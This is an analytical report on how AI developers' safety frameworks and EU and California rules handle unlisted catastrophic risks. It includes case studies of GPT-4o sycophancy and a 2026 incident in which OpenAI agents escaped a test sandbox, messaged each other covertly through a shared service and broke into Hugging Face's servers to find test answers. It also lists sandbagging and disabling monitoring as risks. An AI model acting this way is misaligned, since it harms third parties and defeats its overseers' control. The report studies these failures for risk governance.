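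It is also unclear who is responsible for the document. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI misjudged a risk that was already on its list. OpenAI had warned in the cybersecurity entry of its April 2025 framework that a capable model might get past monitoring or sandboxing (running it in an isolated environment), and that this could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

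### OpenAI's framework for legal duties

OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes it as a public document about specific regulatory obligations and says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

OpenAI's two frameworks have different rules for which risks they include. The newer one covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, with a minimum of 50 deaths or $1 billion in financial damage. An incident that killed 500 people would therefore count as severe under the newer framework, but would fall short of the "thousands" of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. The newer framework's financial minimum is also at least a hundred times lower than the Preparedness Framework's.

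OpenAI's estimates for three of the four categories in this framework vary in how well supported they are. The company calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Its CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) category combines chemical and biological threats, for which it has tests, with nuclear threats, which it can't fully study. An auditor with access to the estimates should ask for a separate estimate for each event, because a single figure for CBRN could hide these differences.

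The newer framework includes harmful manipulation, the category without tiers, even though it would have failed the company's own "measurable" criterion for the tracked list.

OpenAI treats a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule that out. It also treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its capabilities. Both are good ways to handle uncertainty about a capability, but they work only where a threshold exists, so they do not protect against manipulation or unlisted risks.

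### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the case of manipulation

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, focuses on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) and the automation of research. Anthropic does not appear to publish a checklist like OpenAI's, but its periodic risk reports give it regular opportunities to add a threat or revise a definition.

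In an earlier version (2.2, May 2025), Anthropic said it was consulting experts on highly persuasive models, but that this capability was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". It kept cyber operations as an area for investigation, with no formal threshold, much as OpenAI does with its Research Categories.

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. It calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, sets them for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. It also includes a more exploratory approach to misalignment, in which staff watch for models that can reason well enough to undermine human control. Like OpenAI's "plausible"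 criterion, DeepMind's method can miss risks that nobody has foreseen. However, DeepMind has added categories over time, including manipulation in version 3.

Manipulation is a useful test of these rules because the companies treated it differently. Between April and September 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its main framework, Anthropic left it out as too poorly understood, and DeepMind set a threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

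The evidence about manipulation is unlikely to have changed enough in five months to justify both OpenAI's decision and DeepMind's. The entry rules and the companies' judgement probably explain more of the difference. So a category's absence from a framework is only weak evidence that the developer thinks the risk is small.

### The EU Code's duty to search

European law goes further than the developers' own rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires its signatories to put four systemic risks on their lists and to search for others. The four are CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

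The search has three steps. A signatory first lists risks that could come from the model, using five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must consider incidents, near misses, what it learns from released models, and information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. It then analyses the nature and source of each risk on the list, and finally decides which ones are systemic.

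The Code's examples of risks to consider are much broader than the developers' lists, and include risks to public mental health, the environment and non-human welfare, as well as the concentration of power. Many of these would fail OpenAI's five criteria because the harm would be gradual or nobody has a capability test for it.

But a risk can become a candidate more easily than it can stay on the list. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The AI Act, the law behind the Code, also defines systemic risk partly by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects. A signatory could reject every candidate it considers and finish with the same four risks it started with.

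OpenAI's published list has exactly those four. OpenAI describes a process that draws on academics, industry bodies and government agencies, but it doesn't name any candidate risk it rejected. So an outsider can't tell whether the company searched widely and found nothing else that qualified, or barely searched. A list of rejected candidates, with a reason for each, would be the most useful document for an auditor.

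The Code requires signatories to assess a risk even when its size is unknown. They must estimate its probability and severity, but they may do so in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for systemic risks that nobody can yet assess completely from scientific data. Both provisions let signatories list risks in the unknown-impact cells. However, a word like "moderate" can hide that nobody knows the number even roughly.

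The Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for the four specified risks. They may use other criteria to decide whether a risk is acceptable, but only for the risks they add themselves. OpenAI's published framework defines no tiers for manipulation, which seems inconsistent with the Code unless the fuller version the company keeps for regulators contains them.

The Code also has limited reach because companies choose whether to sign it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act still obliges companies outside the Code to assess systemic risks, but they must show another way that they have done so.

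### California's definition and its penalties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk determines what the framework has to cover.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

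- giving expert-level help to create or release a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

"Foreseeable" excludes risks that no reasonable developer could have thought of, but it does not obviously exclude a named risk without numerical estimates. For instance, a developer would find it difficult to argue that loss of control was unforeseeable, even if its probability is very uncertain.

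"Material" is harder to apply, and the Act does not define it. A California court could borrow a test from securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court judged whether an uncertain event was material to investors by weighing its probability against its magnitude. Applying that test requires some idea of both, which people lack for risks in the unknown-unknown cell, so a developer could argue that it had no basis for calling such a risk material. The state could reply that a small chance of a very large harm is material even if nobody can put a number on either the chance or the harm. No court appears to have settled the point.

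The rest of the definition probably excludes more named risks than these two words do. Suppose a model helps criminals steal $1 million from each of 2,000 companies. The total loss is $2 billion, but no single theft comes near the threshold, so the Act covers the case only if a court treats the campaign as one incident. Harm to mental health or to public debate would be even less likely to qualify, since it builds up over many conversations. Harmful manipulation, which the EU requires its signatories to list, is not among the three kinds of conduct.

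The penalties may also affect what developers choose to promise. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that does not follow its own framework. A company could face a penalty if it promised to search every quarter for unlisted risks and then missed a quarter, but not if it had never made the promise. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to commit to as little as the Act allows.

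This effect may not be large, for several reasons. The Act applies these duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for each violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Developers can withdraw a commitment if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. The Act also requires every framework to cover topics such as thresholds, safeguards, internal use and incident response. Bad publicity may worry a large developer more than the fine.

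OpenAI's use of two frameworks is consistent with the worry but doesn't prove it. The company names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the one that applies under the Act. It keeps its Research Categories in the Preparedness Framework, where breaking a promise would probably not bring this penalty. OpenAI's more ordinary explanation is that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. The Preparedness Framework is also older than the law. There is no public evidence that any developer has narrowed a commitment for fear of a penalty.

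A company can remove much of the danger by wording its commitments carefully. It can keep a commitment such as "We will hold two search sessions a year and record what they find", and prove that it did, but any company that promises to "identify all emerging risks" will break that promise.

### Where the listed categories fall in the grid

A category such as "cyber offence" is too broad to sort, so the table below uses one example event per category, considered over the next 12 months. The sorting is based on what an outsider could establish from public information in December 2026.

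Whether a risk's probability is known depends on how the event is defined. Criminals already use AI models in cyberattacks, so another such attack is close to certain, but the probability of one that causes more than $1 billion of damage is unknown. Manipulation is similar. OpenAI already investigates influence operations that use its products, but reviewers can disagree about how much harm any of them does.

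Every category named in the published lists falls into one of the unknown-impact cells. This is because the developers and the law set minimum levels of harm or describe what a model can do, and neither gives a range with an upper limit.

| Category | Where it appears | Event | Probability | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI (tracked), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EU Code, SB 53 | A novice uses a model to make and release a known agent | Unknown | Unknown |
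| Cyber offence | OpenAI (tracked), Google DeepMind, EU Code, SB 53 | Criminals use a frontier model in an attack on a company | Known: close to certain | Unknown |
| AI self-improvement | OpenAI (tracked), Anthropic, Google DeepMind | A released model meets OpenAI's High threshold | Known: GPT-6.2 Astra already has | Unknown |
| Loss of control | OpenAI (legal framework), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EU Code, SB 53 | A model takes lasting control of its developer's computers | Unknown | Unknown |
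| Harmful manipulation | OpenAI (legal framework), Google DeepMind, EU Code | Someone uses a model in an influence operation | Known: close to certain | Unknown (disputed) |
| Long-range autonomy | OpenAI (Research Category) | A model completes a major cyberattack without human direction | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sandbagging | OpenAI (Research Category) | A model hides a dangerous ability during tests before release | Unknown: success would hide the evidence | Unknown |
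| Autonomous replication and adaptation | OpenAI (Research Category) | A model copies itself to outside computers and runs there for a month | Unknown | Unknown |
| Undermining safeguards | OpenAI (Research Category) | A model disables its monitoring during real use | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | OpenAI (Research Category; part of CBRN in its legal framework), Google DeepMind, EU Code, SB 53 | A group uses a model to build a radiological device | Unknown outside classified work | Unknown |

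## OpenAI's "Unknown Unknowns" entry, 2023 to 2025

Every category in the table above has a name, but for sixteen months one developer, OpenAI, also had a formal place for risks without one. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a draft dated 18 December 2023, includes a section called "Unknown unknowns" and a row with the same title in a sample scorecard. OpenAI used the term for categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had identified yet.

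### A duty to search

The second of the draft's five elements is "Seeking out unknown-unknowns". OpenAI promised to continually identify, analyse and track new categories of catastrophic risk. The four categories it tracked at the time were cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy, a list it called "almost certainly not exhaustive". It had looked for the smallest set of warning signs that would cover any catastrophe its staff could reasonably envision, so the search for unknown unknowns had to cover any others.

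OpenAI's Preparedness team had to monitor for unknown unknowns and argue for adding any new risk category that emerged. The company also promised to follow new research and watch for misuse of its models. The team would send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. To propose a new category, the team had to supply the new wording and the evidence for and against adding it. The advisory group would assess the case and leadership would decide, though the board could reverse the decision. If a severe risk developed quickly, the team could ask for a faster review.

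This made someone responsible for the search, set how often they had to report, and established how their findings would lead to a decision. OpenAI now publishes less than this for its Research Categories. But the company did not say how much searching was enough, or how strong the evidence had to be before a vague worry became a category. Monitoring misuse also finds a harm only after somebody has started to cause it.

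In its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI*, OpenAI told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that the framework committed the company to "ongoing vigilance" for risks not yet identified.

### A rating of Low

The sample scorecard has five rows, one for each tracked category and one for unknown unknowns. Each row has one rating before safeguards and one after, on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. Both ratings for unknown unknowns are Low.

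OpenAI labelled the scorecard a template, said its specifics were all illustrative, and filled the sample test results with placeholders such as "X%", so these ratings can't be taken as OpenAI's view of unlisted risks. The row is still worth examining because anyone who adds a similar line to a risk register will face the same difficulties.

The unknown unknowns row has no sample evidence, although OpenAI wrote a page of it for each of the other four rows. For persuasion, OpenAI imagined testing whether a model could write a phishing email that got employees to hand over their login details. OpenAI also defined all four levels for each tracked category, but for unknown unknowns it gave only the general meaning of Low, that a kind of risk is "not yet a significant problem". A Low in this row could mean that staff had searched hard and found nothing, or that nobody had searched.

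It is also unclear what would raise the rating. Suppose the team discovers that a model can help someone start a bank run, and gives that risk its own row. The unknown-unknowns rating could reasonably fall, because one fewer risk is unlisted, or rise, because the list was less complete than staff believed. OpenAI gave no rule for choosing between the two.

Unlisted risks are also hard to rate after safeguards. OpenAI planned to measure risk before safeguards partly by adapting models to a particular kind of misuse, then repeat the tests with the safeguards in place. It couldn't do this for a misuse that nobody had identified. Some general precautions, such as limiting a model to trusted users, probably reduce unlisted risks, but the tests wouldn't show by how much.

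In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the search for unknown unknowns, judging them likely to be the most important risks. Mowshowitz also gave GPT-4-Turbo rough scores on a scale where 1 is Low and 4 is Critical. Unknown unknowns got 2.2, the highest of the five categories. Mowshowitz cited no test for this figure, and it's hard to think of one that would show whether 2.2 or Low was more accurate.

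Under the draft, OpenAI could not deploy a model that scored above Medium after safeguards. If that rule applied to the fifth row, somebody could have used a meaningless rating to block a release without being able to identify a danger. More likely, the row would have stayed at Low, because nobody could have proved that rating wrong.

### The Preparedness Challenge

In late 2023, OpenAI invited anyone to propose catastrophic misuses of its models. It later described this contest, the Preparedness Challenge, as part of its work on unknown unknowns. OpenAI said it received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages. Staff graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, the scale of the potential damage and clarity. The ten best each won $25,000 in API credits, which pay for use of OpenAI's models.

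OpenAI named nine of the ten winners. One described how to cause a financial crisis in a strategically important country, and another how to make planes crash by interfering with radio frequencies. Two others described tampering with a patient's dosage and stopping people from getting medical care. Some entries were closer to risks already on the list, such as large-scale ransomware attacks, which belong under cybersecurity.

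Roughly 70% of entrants, however, stressed that the models could make malicious people more persuasive, for instance in radicalising others online or influencing politics. Persuasion was already one of OpenAI's categories. If there were 300 entries, only about 90 would have emphasised something else.

The wording of the contest probably contributed to this. Its announcement listed four kinds of catastrophic risk, with "individualized persuasion" first. On its *Preparedness Challenge* page, OpenAI asked entrants to imagine being a malicious actor with unrestricted access to specific models, including ones that generated speech and images, which are natural tools for deceiving people. Entrants could propose a misuse from the announced categories or from another one, so an entry on persuasion was a valid answer.

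The contest is decent evidence that an open call can bring in specific, technically detailed scenarios that a small team might not have written. It also suggests that most people asked for surprises will describe something already under discussion. Grading on uniqueness helped counter this tendency, as none of the nine published titles is about radicalisation, polarisation or political influence.

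The 70% figure is weak evidence of how dangerous persuasion is. Entrants had read the same announcement and probably much of the same news, so the hundreds who agreed did not reach their judgements independently. The contest also doesn't show how many unlisted risks remained. OpenAI says the exercise helped it find new types of risk, but it hasn't published how many entries described something its staff had not already considered.

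The question was also limited to deliberate misuse, which excludes accidents and models that act against their developers' wishes. It covered only the models of 2023, so risks from later abilities were unlikely to come up. The misuses had to be unique "while still being probable", which may have discouraged people from submitting their strangest ideas.

None of the nine published scenarios became its own category in version 2 of the framework. OpenAI may still have used the contest entries to design tests within its existing categories, but an outsider can't trace any entry to a change in what the company did.

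*What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) describes a later contest with a narrower aim. In August 2025, OpenAI offered a $500,000 prize pool to people who found "novel" vulnerabilities in its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by a participant, ndurner, reports more than 600 submissions. Because entrants had access to the models, they could demonstrate a flaw instead of imagining one. A new way past a model's safeguards is useful to know about, but it is usually a new route to a harm already on the list.

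### The published scorecards

The "Unknown Unknowns" row seems never to have appeared in a real scorecard. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (August 2024) gives results for four categories. The scorecards in OpenAI's system card for o3-mini and its *GPT-4.5 system card* each have four rows, as does the o1-preview scorecard reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*.

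| Row | Sample in the 2023 draft (before / after safeguards) | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o3-mini | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low / Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| CBRN | Low / Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium / Low | Medium (borderline) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Medium / Low | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Unknown unknowns | Low / Low | No row | No row | No row | No row |

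Although the row was missing, OpenAI still asked the outside red teamers who tested GPT-4o to explore what the model could do and to assess new risks. During testing, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice. In one recording, it shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice like the red teamer's. OpenAI called this problem unauthorised voice generation and added a classifier that blocks any voice outside an approved set. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation from the approved voices.

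This surprise was far less serious than a catastrophe, and OpenAI already knew that people could misuse synthetic voices. But staff noticed something they had not planned for, described it, added a safeguard and estimated the residual risk, all without a row for unknown unknowns.

### The row disappears

Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, omits the row and the section on unknown unknowns. It also omits the sample scorecard, because OpenAI had renamed the scorecard a Capabilities Report, which assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold. The first system card under the new version, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, covers the three tracked categories.

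OpenAI did not announce the removal. Its change log for version 2 lists twelve key changes, including a lower priority for safety drills and the end of the Low and Medium ratings, but does not mention unknown unknowns. An auditor should compare two versions of a framework directly, because a developer's summary of the changes may omit an important one.

Version 2 keeps part of the search for unknown risk categories, in a weaker form. OpenAI says it decides which risks to track through a "holistic" assessment that draws on internal research and outside experts. It also promises to review the tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant, and the whole framework at least once a year. But version 2 doesn't assign a team specifically to look for unknown categories, and it drops the monthly report. OpenAI may have kept both internally.

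### Two judgements on the entry

A reviewer on an online forum welcomed the entry's removal, writing in a footnote to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the entry "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". The published scorecards support this criticism of the scorecard row, but it is too harsh on the search for unknown risks, because OpenAI had run a contest and asked red teamers to look for new risks.

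Mowshowitz took the opposite view in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that OpenAI now planned to revise the framework once an unknown risk became known, whereas the old entry was meant to treat such risks as a threat before anyone had identified them. Mowshowitz also objected to the assumption that staff can list every risk in advance, especially when a model may be more capable than the people assessing it.

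*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a broader criticism. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published it in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. The essay compares AI development to crossing a minefield. A developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and also avoid those it can't yet detect. After reviewing the frameworks of five developers, the essay concluded that provision for threats nobody yet understands was "largely absent".

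They reached this conclusion after reviewing OpenAI's 2023 draft, which still included the row. They credited OpenAI only with mentioning unknown unknowns in passing. They want developers to estimate total risk, including risk from unknown sources, and to be prepared to stop when that total is too high. In their view, sound engineering requires a numerical estimate, even if it is a guess.

Collman and colleagues are right that a list of named risks can't show that the total risk is acceptable. But a number for unlisted risk needs some basis, or it will be as uninformative as the Low rating in the sample scorecard. Their other comparison, with the petroleum industry, is easier to act on. Petroleum companies investigate accidents and near misses partly to find risks they had not recorded, then document those risks with either a plan or a manager's explicit acceptance.

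Giving unknown unknowns their own row was a poor idea, because the row required a rating that no evidence could clearly raise or lower. OpenAI was right to search for them, but it published too little about how the search was going. Someone who keeps a register can leave out the rating and list the search as a recurring task, with an owner, the date of the last search, what it covered, and what happened to each risk it found. An auditor can check all of these without having to guess the size of a risk that nobody has thought of.

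### Persuasion leaves and returns

OpenAI removed persuasion in version 2, fifteen months after the contest in which most entrants had stressed it. Persuasion was the only category OpenAI had rated Medium in all four scorecards above. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, under a headline that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI gave a narrower explanation, that persuasion did not fit its new criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

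The forum reviewer agreed with this decision, despite some worry about manipulation and deception, but Mowshowitz disagreed. The 2023 draft had defined Critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Mowshowitz argued that society could not cope with such a model, and that people might not try to undo the harm because the model would have persuaded them not to. By that argument, persuasion could meet the "irremediable" part of OpenAI's last criterion even if the harm built up slowly. A Medium rating, far below Critical, meant only that a model was about as persuasive as typical human writing.

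The topic returned as harmful manipulation in OpenAI's 2026 framework for legal duties, probably more because of the EU Code than because of any search by OpenAI.

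## Checking the frameworks for gaps: scores and incidents

OpenAI dropped its formal search for unknown unknowns in 2025. Outsiders can check whether other developers promise anything similar by scoring their frameworks against fixed criteria. Checking whether developers had listed the kinds of events behind past incidents helps show whether the gaps matter. Almost no framework commits its developer to look for unlisted risks, but the best-known incidents of 2025 and 2026 mostly involved risks that somebody had already named.

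### SaferAI's scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management.

A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% if it treats it partially with few details, and 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps. The higher levels are 75%, 90% and 100%. A company that says it "may" do something scores lower than one that says it will.

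To get full marks for identifying unknown risks, a framework must commit the developer to a dedicated search before releasing a frontier model. The developer must also state in the framework the time, access and other resources the searchers will get, and why they have the right expertise. A search by the company's own staff counts for 70% of this score and a search by outsiders for 30%. The searchers can look for new kinds of risk or new routes to known ones, so the criterion covers somewhat more than unlisted risks.

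Nine of the twelve companies scored 0%: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Amazon scored 10% for describing a network of red teamers who surface "early insights into emerging critical capabilities", but it did not promise to have them look for new kinds of risk. NVIDIA and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 10% for an internal search and 0% for an external one, for a combined score of 7%.

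These results have little effect on the overall scores. Identifying unknown risks makes up a fifth of the risk identification score, which is a quarter of the total, so a perfect search would add only five percentage points, raising OpenAI's overall score from 33% to 38%. Anthropic came first with 34% and the median was 18%, but these overall scores are weak evidence of whether a company looks for unlisted risks.

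SaferAI also found that no company had published severity or probability scores for its risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm could come about. No company had set a limit on acceptable risk that combined a probability with an amount of harm, such as SaferAI's example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

Cohere had the lowest overall score (8%) but came closest to an ordinary risk register. It rates the likelihood and severity of different harms in words, from Low to Very High, but not for specific risk models. NVIDIA has a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but SaferAI found no sign that the company had connected it to any scenario.

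### What the scores say about the grid

Besides the missing search for unlisted risks, the published documents of all twelve companies lack figures for the risks they name. An outsider therefore has to put those named risks in the unknown-impact cells, so the claim that these cells are empty is wrong for published documents.

The claim is more plausible as a suspicion about what companies leave out. Cohere excluded nuclear and radiological risks, along with autonomy and self-replication, partly because studies of their likelihood were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". This is the clearest published example of a company deliberately leaving out risks whose likelihood nobody could estimate well.

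Cohere at least gave a reason for its exclusions. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining theirs, and SaferAI found no justification in Amazon's framework for leaving out manipulation and loss of control. When a company gives no reason, readers can't tell whether its staff judged a risk to be small, found it impossible to measure, or never discussed it.

### How far to trust the scores

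SaferAI read companies' documents and did not inspect their practices. For example, Anthropic had described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but SaferAI gave it no credit because the company might have stopped. OpenAI discovered through exploratory testing that GPT-4o sometimes imitated users' voices, but that kind of testing would also have earned no credit unless OpenAI's framework promised it. This method can also give a company too much credit if it doesn't keep its commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results.

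SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, not version 3, which came out in February 2026 and introduced the regular risk reports. Citations of the 0% should therefore specify version 2.2.

Scoring involved judgement. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the results. They published their reasons for every score, so readers can easily find where they disagree. For instance, Google DeepMind writes in its framework that it will "continue to assess whether there are other risk domains" where severe harm may arise. SaferAI gave the framework 0% for searching before release and 10% for searching afterwards, but another scorer might well have given it 10% for both. That would change the count of nine zeros but not the broader result, because a score of 10% still means only a bare acknowledgement.

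SaferAI discloses that it contributed to G42's framework, which it ranked third overall with a score of 24%. This conflict of interest probably matters little for unknown risks, where G42 scored 7%, but it is a reason for caution about the ranking. The criteria come from a risk management proposal that SaferAI staff co-wrote, so a low score partly measures how far a framework differs from SaferAI's own idea of good practice.

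### Where the Future of Life Institute differs

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute described, but did not score, how companies identified unknown risks. It listed activities at four developers that SaferAI had scored 0%. The table shows these notes alongside SaferAI's scores and the safety framework grades from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July.

| Developer | SaferAI: search before release | SaferAI: monitoring for novel risks after release | Future of Life Institute's notes, November 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
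|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 5% | Red teaming and bug bounties, but no stated measures before release | B- |
| OpenAI | 0% | 10% | Red teaming and bug bounties for unknown vulnerabilities | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | Continuing assessment of other risk domains | C |
| Meta | 0% | 63% | Workshops with experts, then new tests for anything they identify | C- |
| xAI | 0% | 5% | No dedicated process | D |

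SaferAI gave Meta 0% for searching for unknown risks before release but 63% for monitoring for them afterwards, the highest monitoring score of any company. Meta also said it might add new risk domains to its list and would design tests for them. Citing only the 0% would therefore be accurate but misleading. SaferAI criticized Meta's process for starting only once a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, which may be too late to notice weaker abilities.

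SaferAI's stricter reading seems right for Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies pay bug bounties to people who report flaws, and most of those people look for ways to break into a system or get past a filter. They might find a new kind of harm by chance, but nobody has asked them to look for one.

The Future of Life Institute also compared the frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice, which says that model evaluations should include open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours". Developers that signed the Code's safety chapter, such as OpenAI and xAI, have therefore committed to some of what SaferAI was looking for. SaferAI missed this because it scored only the frameworks. An auditor should read both the framework and the Code before concluding that a company has made no commitment.

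The July 2026 grades look much more favorable than SaferAI's percentages, but the scales differ, so a B- from one doesn't contradict a 34% from the other. The institute asked seven experts to review the evidence, let them choose their own weights, and averaged their grades. The panel graded Google DeepMind's framework above Meta's, whereas SaferAI put Meta ahead by one point overall. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, and some of the documents had changed since SaferAI rated them.

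The grades are not independent confirmation either, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. They also cover each framework as a whole, with no separate grade for unknown risks, so they can't show whether companies have become better at searching for them since 2025.

### Testing the lists against incidents

A poor score would matter less if the listed risks were the ones that caused trouble. We use the five cases below to test this. For each one, we ask whether the developer had listed that kind of event, whether anyone had estimated the harm or was watching for it, and how the event was discovered.

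An event counts as "listed" here if it appeared in any published document in force at the time, including a system card or a set of rules for the model's behaviour. Checking only safety frameworks would wrongly count some familiar risks as surprises.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, after users complained.

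*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why OpenAI released a sycophantic model update. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of its tests before release specifically measured sycophancy.

OpenAI already knew about the risk, since its Model Spec told models not to be sycophantic. The Preparedness Framework, whose second version was ten days old, did not cover the behaviour, and it would have been hard to argue that flattery met the framework's severity bar by causing thousands of deaths. OpenAI had built no test that would have connected the two documents.

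OpenAI had removed persuasion from its tracked categories in the same version, but keeping it would probably not have helped, because persuasion tests measure whether a model can change people's minds, and a sycophantic model agrees with what they already think.

### Emotional reliance and delusion

OpenAI had also named emotional reliance well before it became a public controversy. In the GPT-4o system card of August 2024, it reported that some early testers used language suggesting a bond with the model, and said the subject needed further study. This was roughly equivalent to a register entry with no estimate of the harm.

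Since then, people have brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies, including OpenAI and Google. According to the Future of Life Institute, the plaintiffs allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who then died by suicide. A court has to decide in each case whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and about 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

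These figures estimate how often something happens but leave the harm unknown. Some of the 560,000 people would have been ill without ChatGPT, some may have become worse because of it, and others may have got useful advice. To estimate the impact, somebody would need to compare them with similar people who did not use a chatbot. This is a real example of a risk with a known probability and an unknown impact.

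Outside assessors have the same difficulty. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its index probably understates current harms, because AI-associated psychosis, self-harm and wrongful deaths are hard to quantify or attribute.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The 2026 breach of Hugging Face began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack computer systems. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. The models got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers instead of solving the test tasks as intended.

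The published record is unusually detailed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to 12 May, when an agent (a model that can act by itself) left a note for other agents in a shared software service. Agents that were supposed to work separately used the service as a message board. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not know how significant these findings were.

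On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Security staff opened an incident, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had a message board again, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face. They took a limited amount of private data and gained extensive control of some of its servers.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said that Hugging Face's security team had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and was already reconstructing the attack when the companies made contact. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI staff investigated an alert on 19 July and connected it to the breach a day later.

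OpenAI's Preparedness Framework warned about models that escape isolation, and its framework for legal duties had included loss of control since May. The legal framework also covers some models used only inside the company, for risks that result from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". So about six weeks before the breach, OpenAI had a written basis for treating an unreleased model as dangerous.

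OpenAI's monitors did not run on these tests. It had concentrated monitoring on training runs for its most capable models and on staff use of those models, which it considered the highest-risk work. OpenAI had underestimated the model when it ranked these risks, though ranking risks is sensible when monitoring is expensive, and the new system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," the company's chief scientist said afterwards, as Constantin reports.

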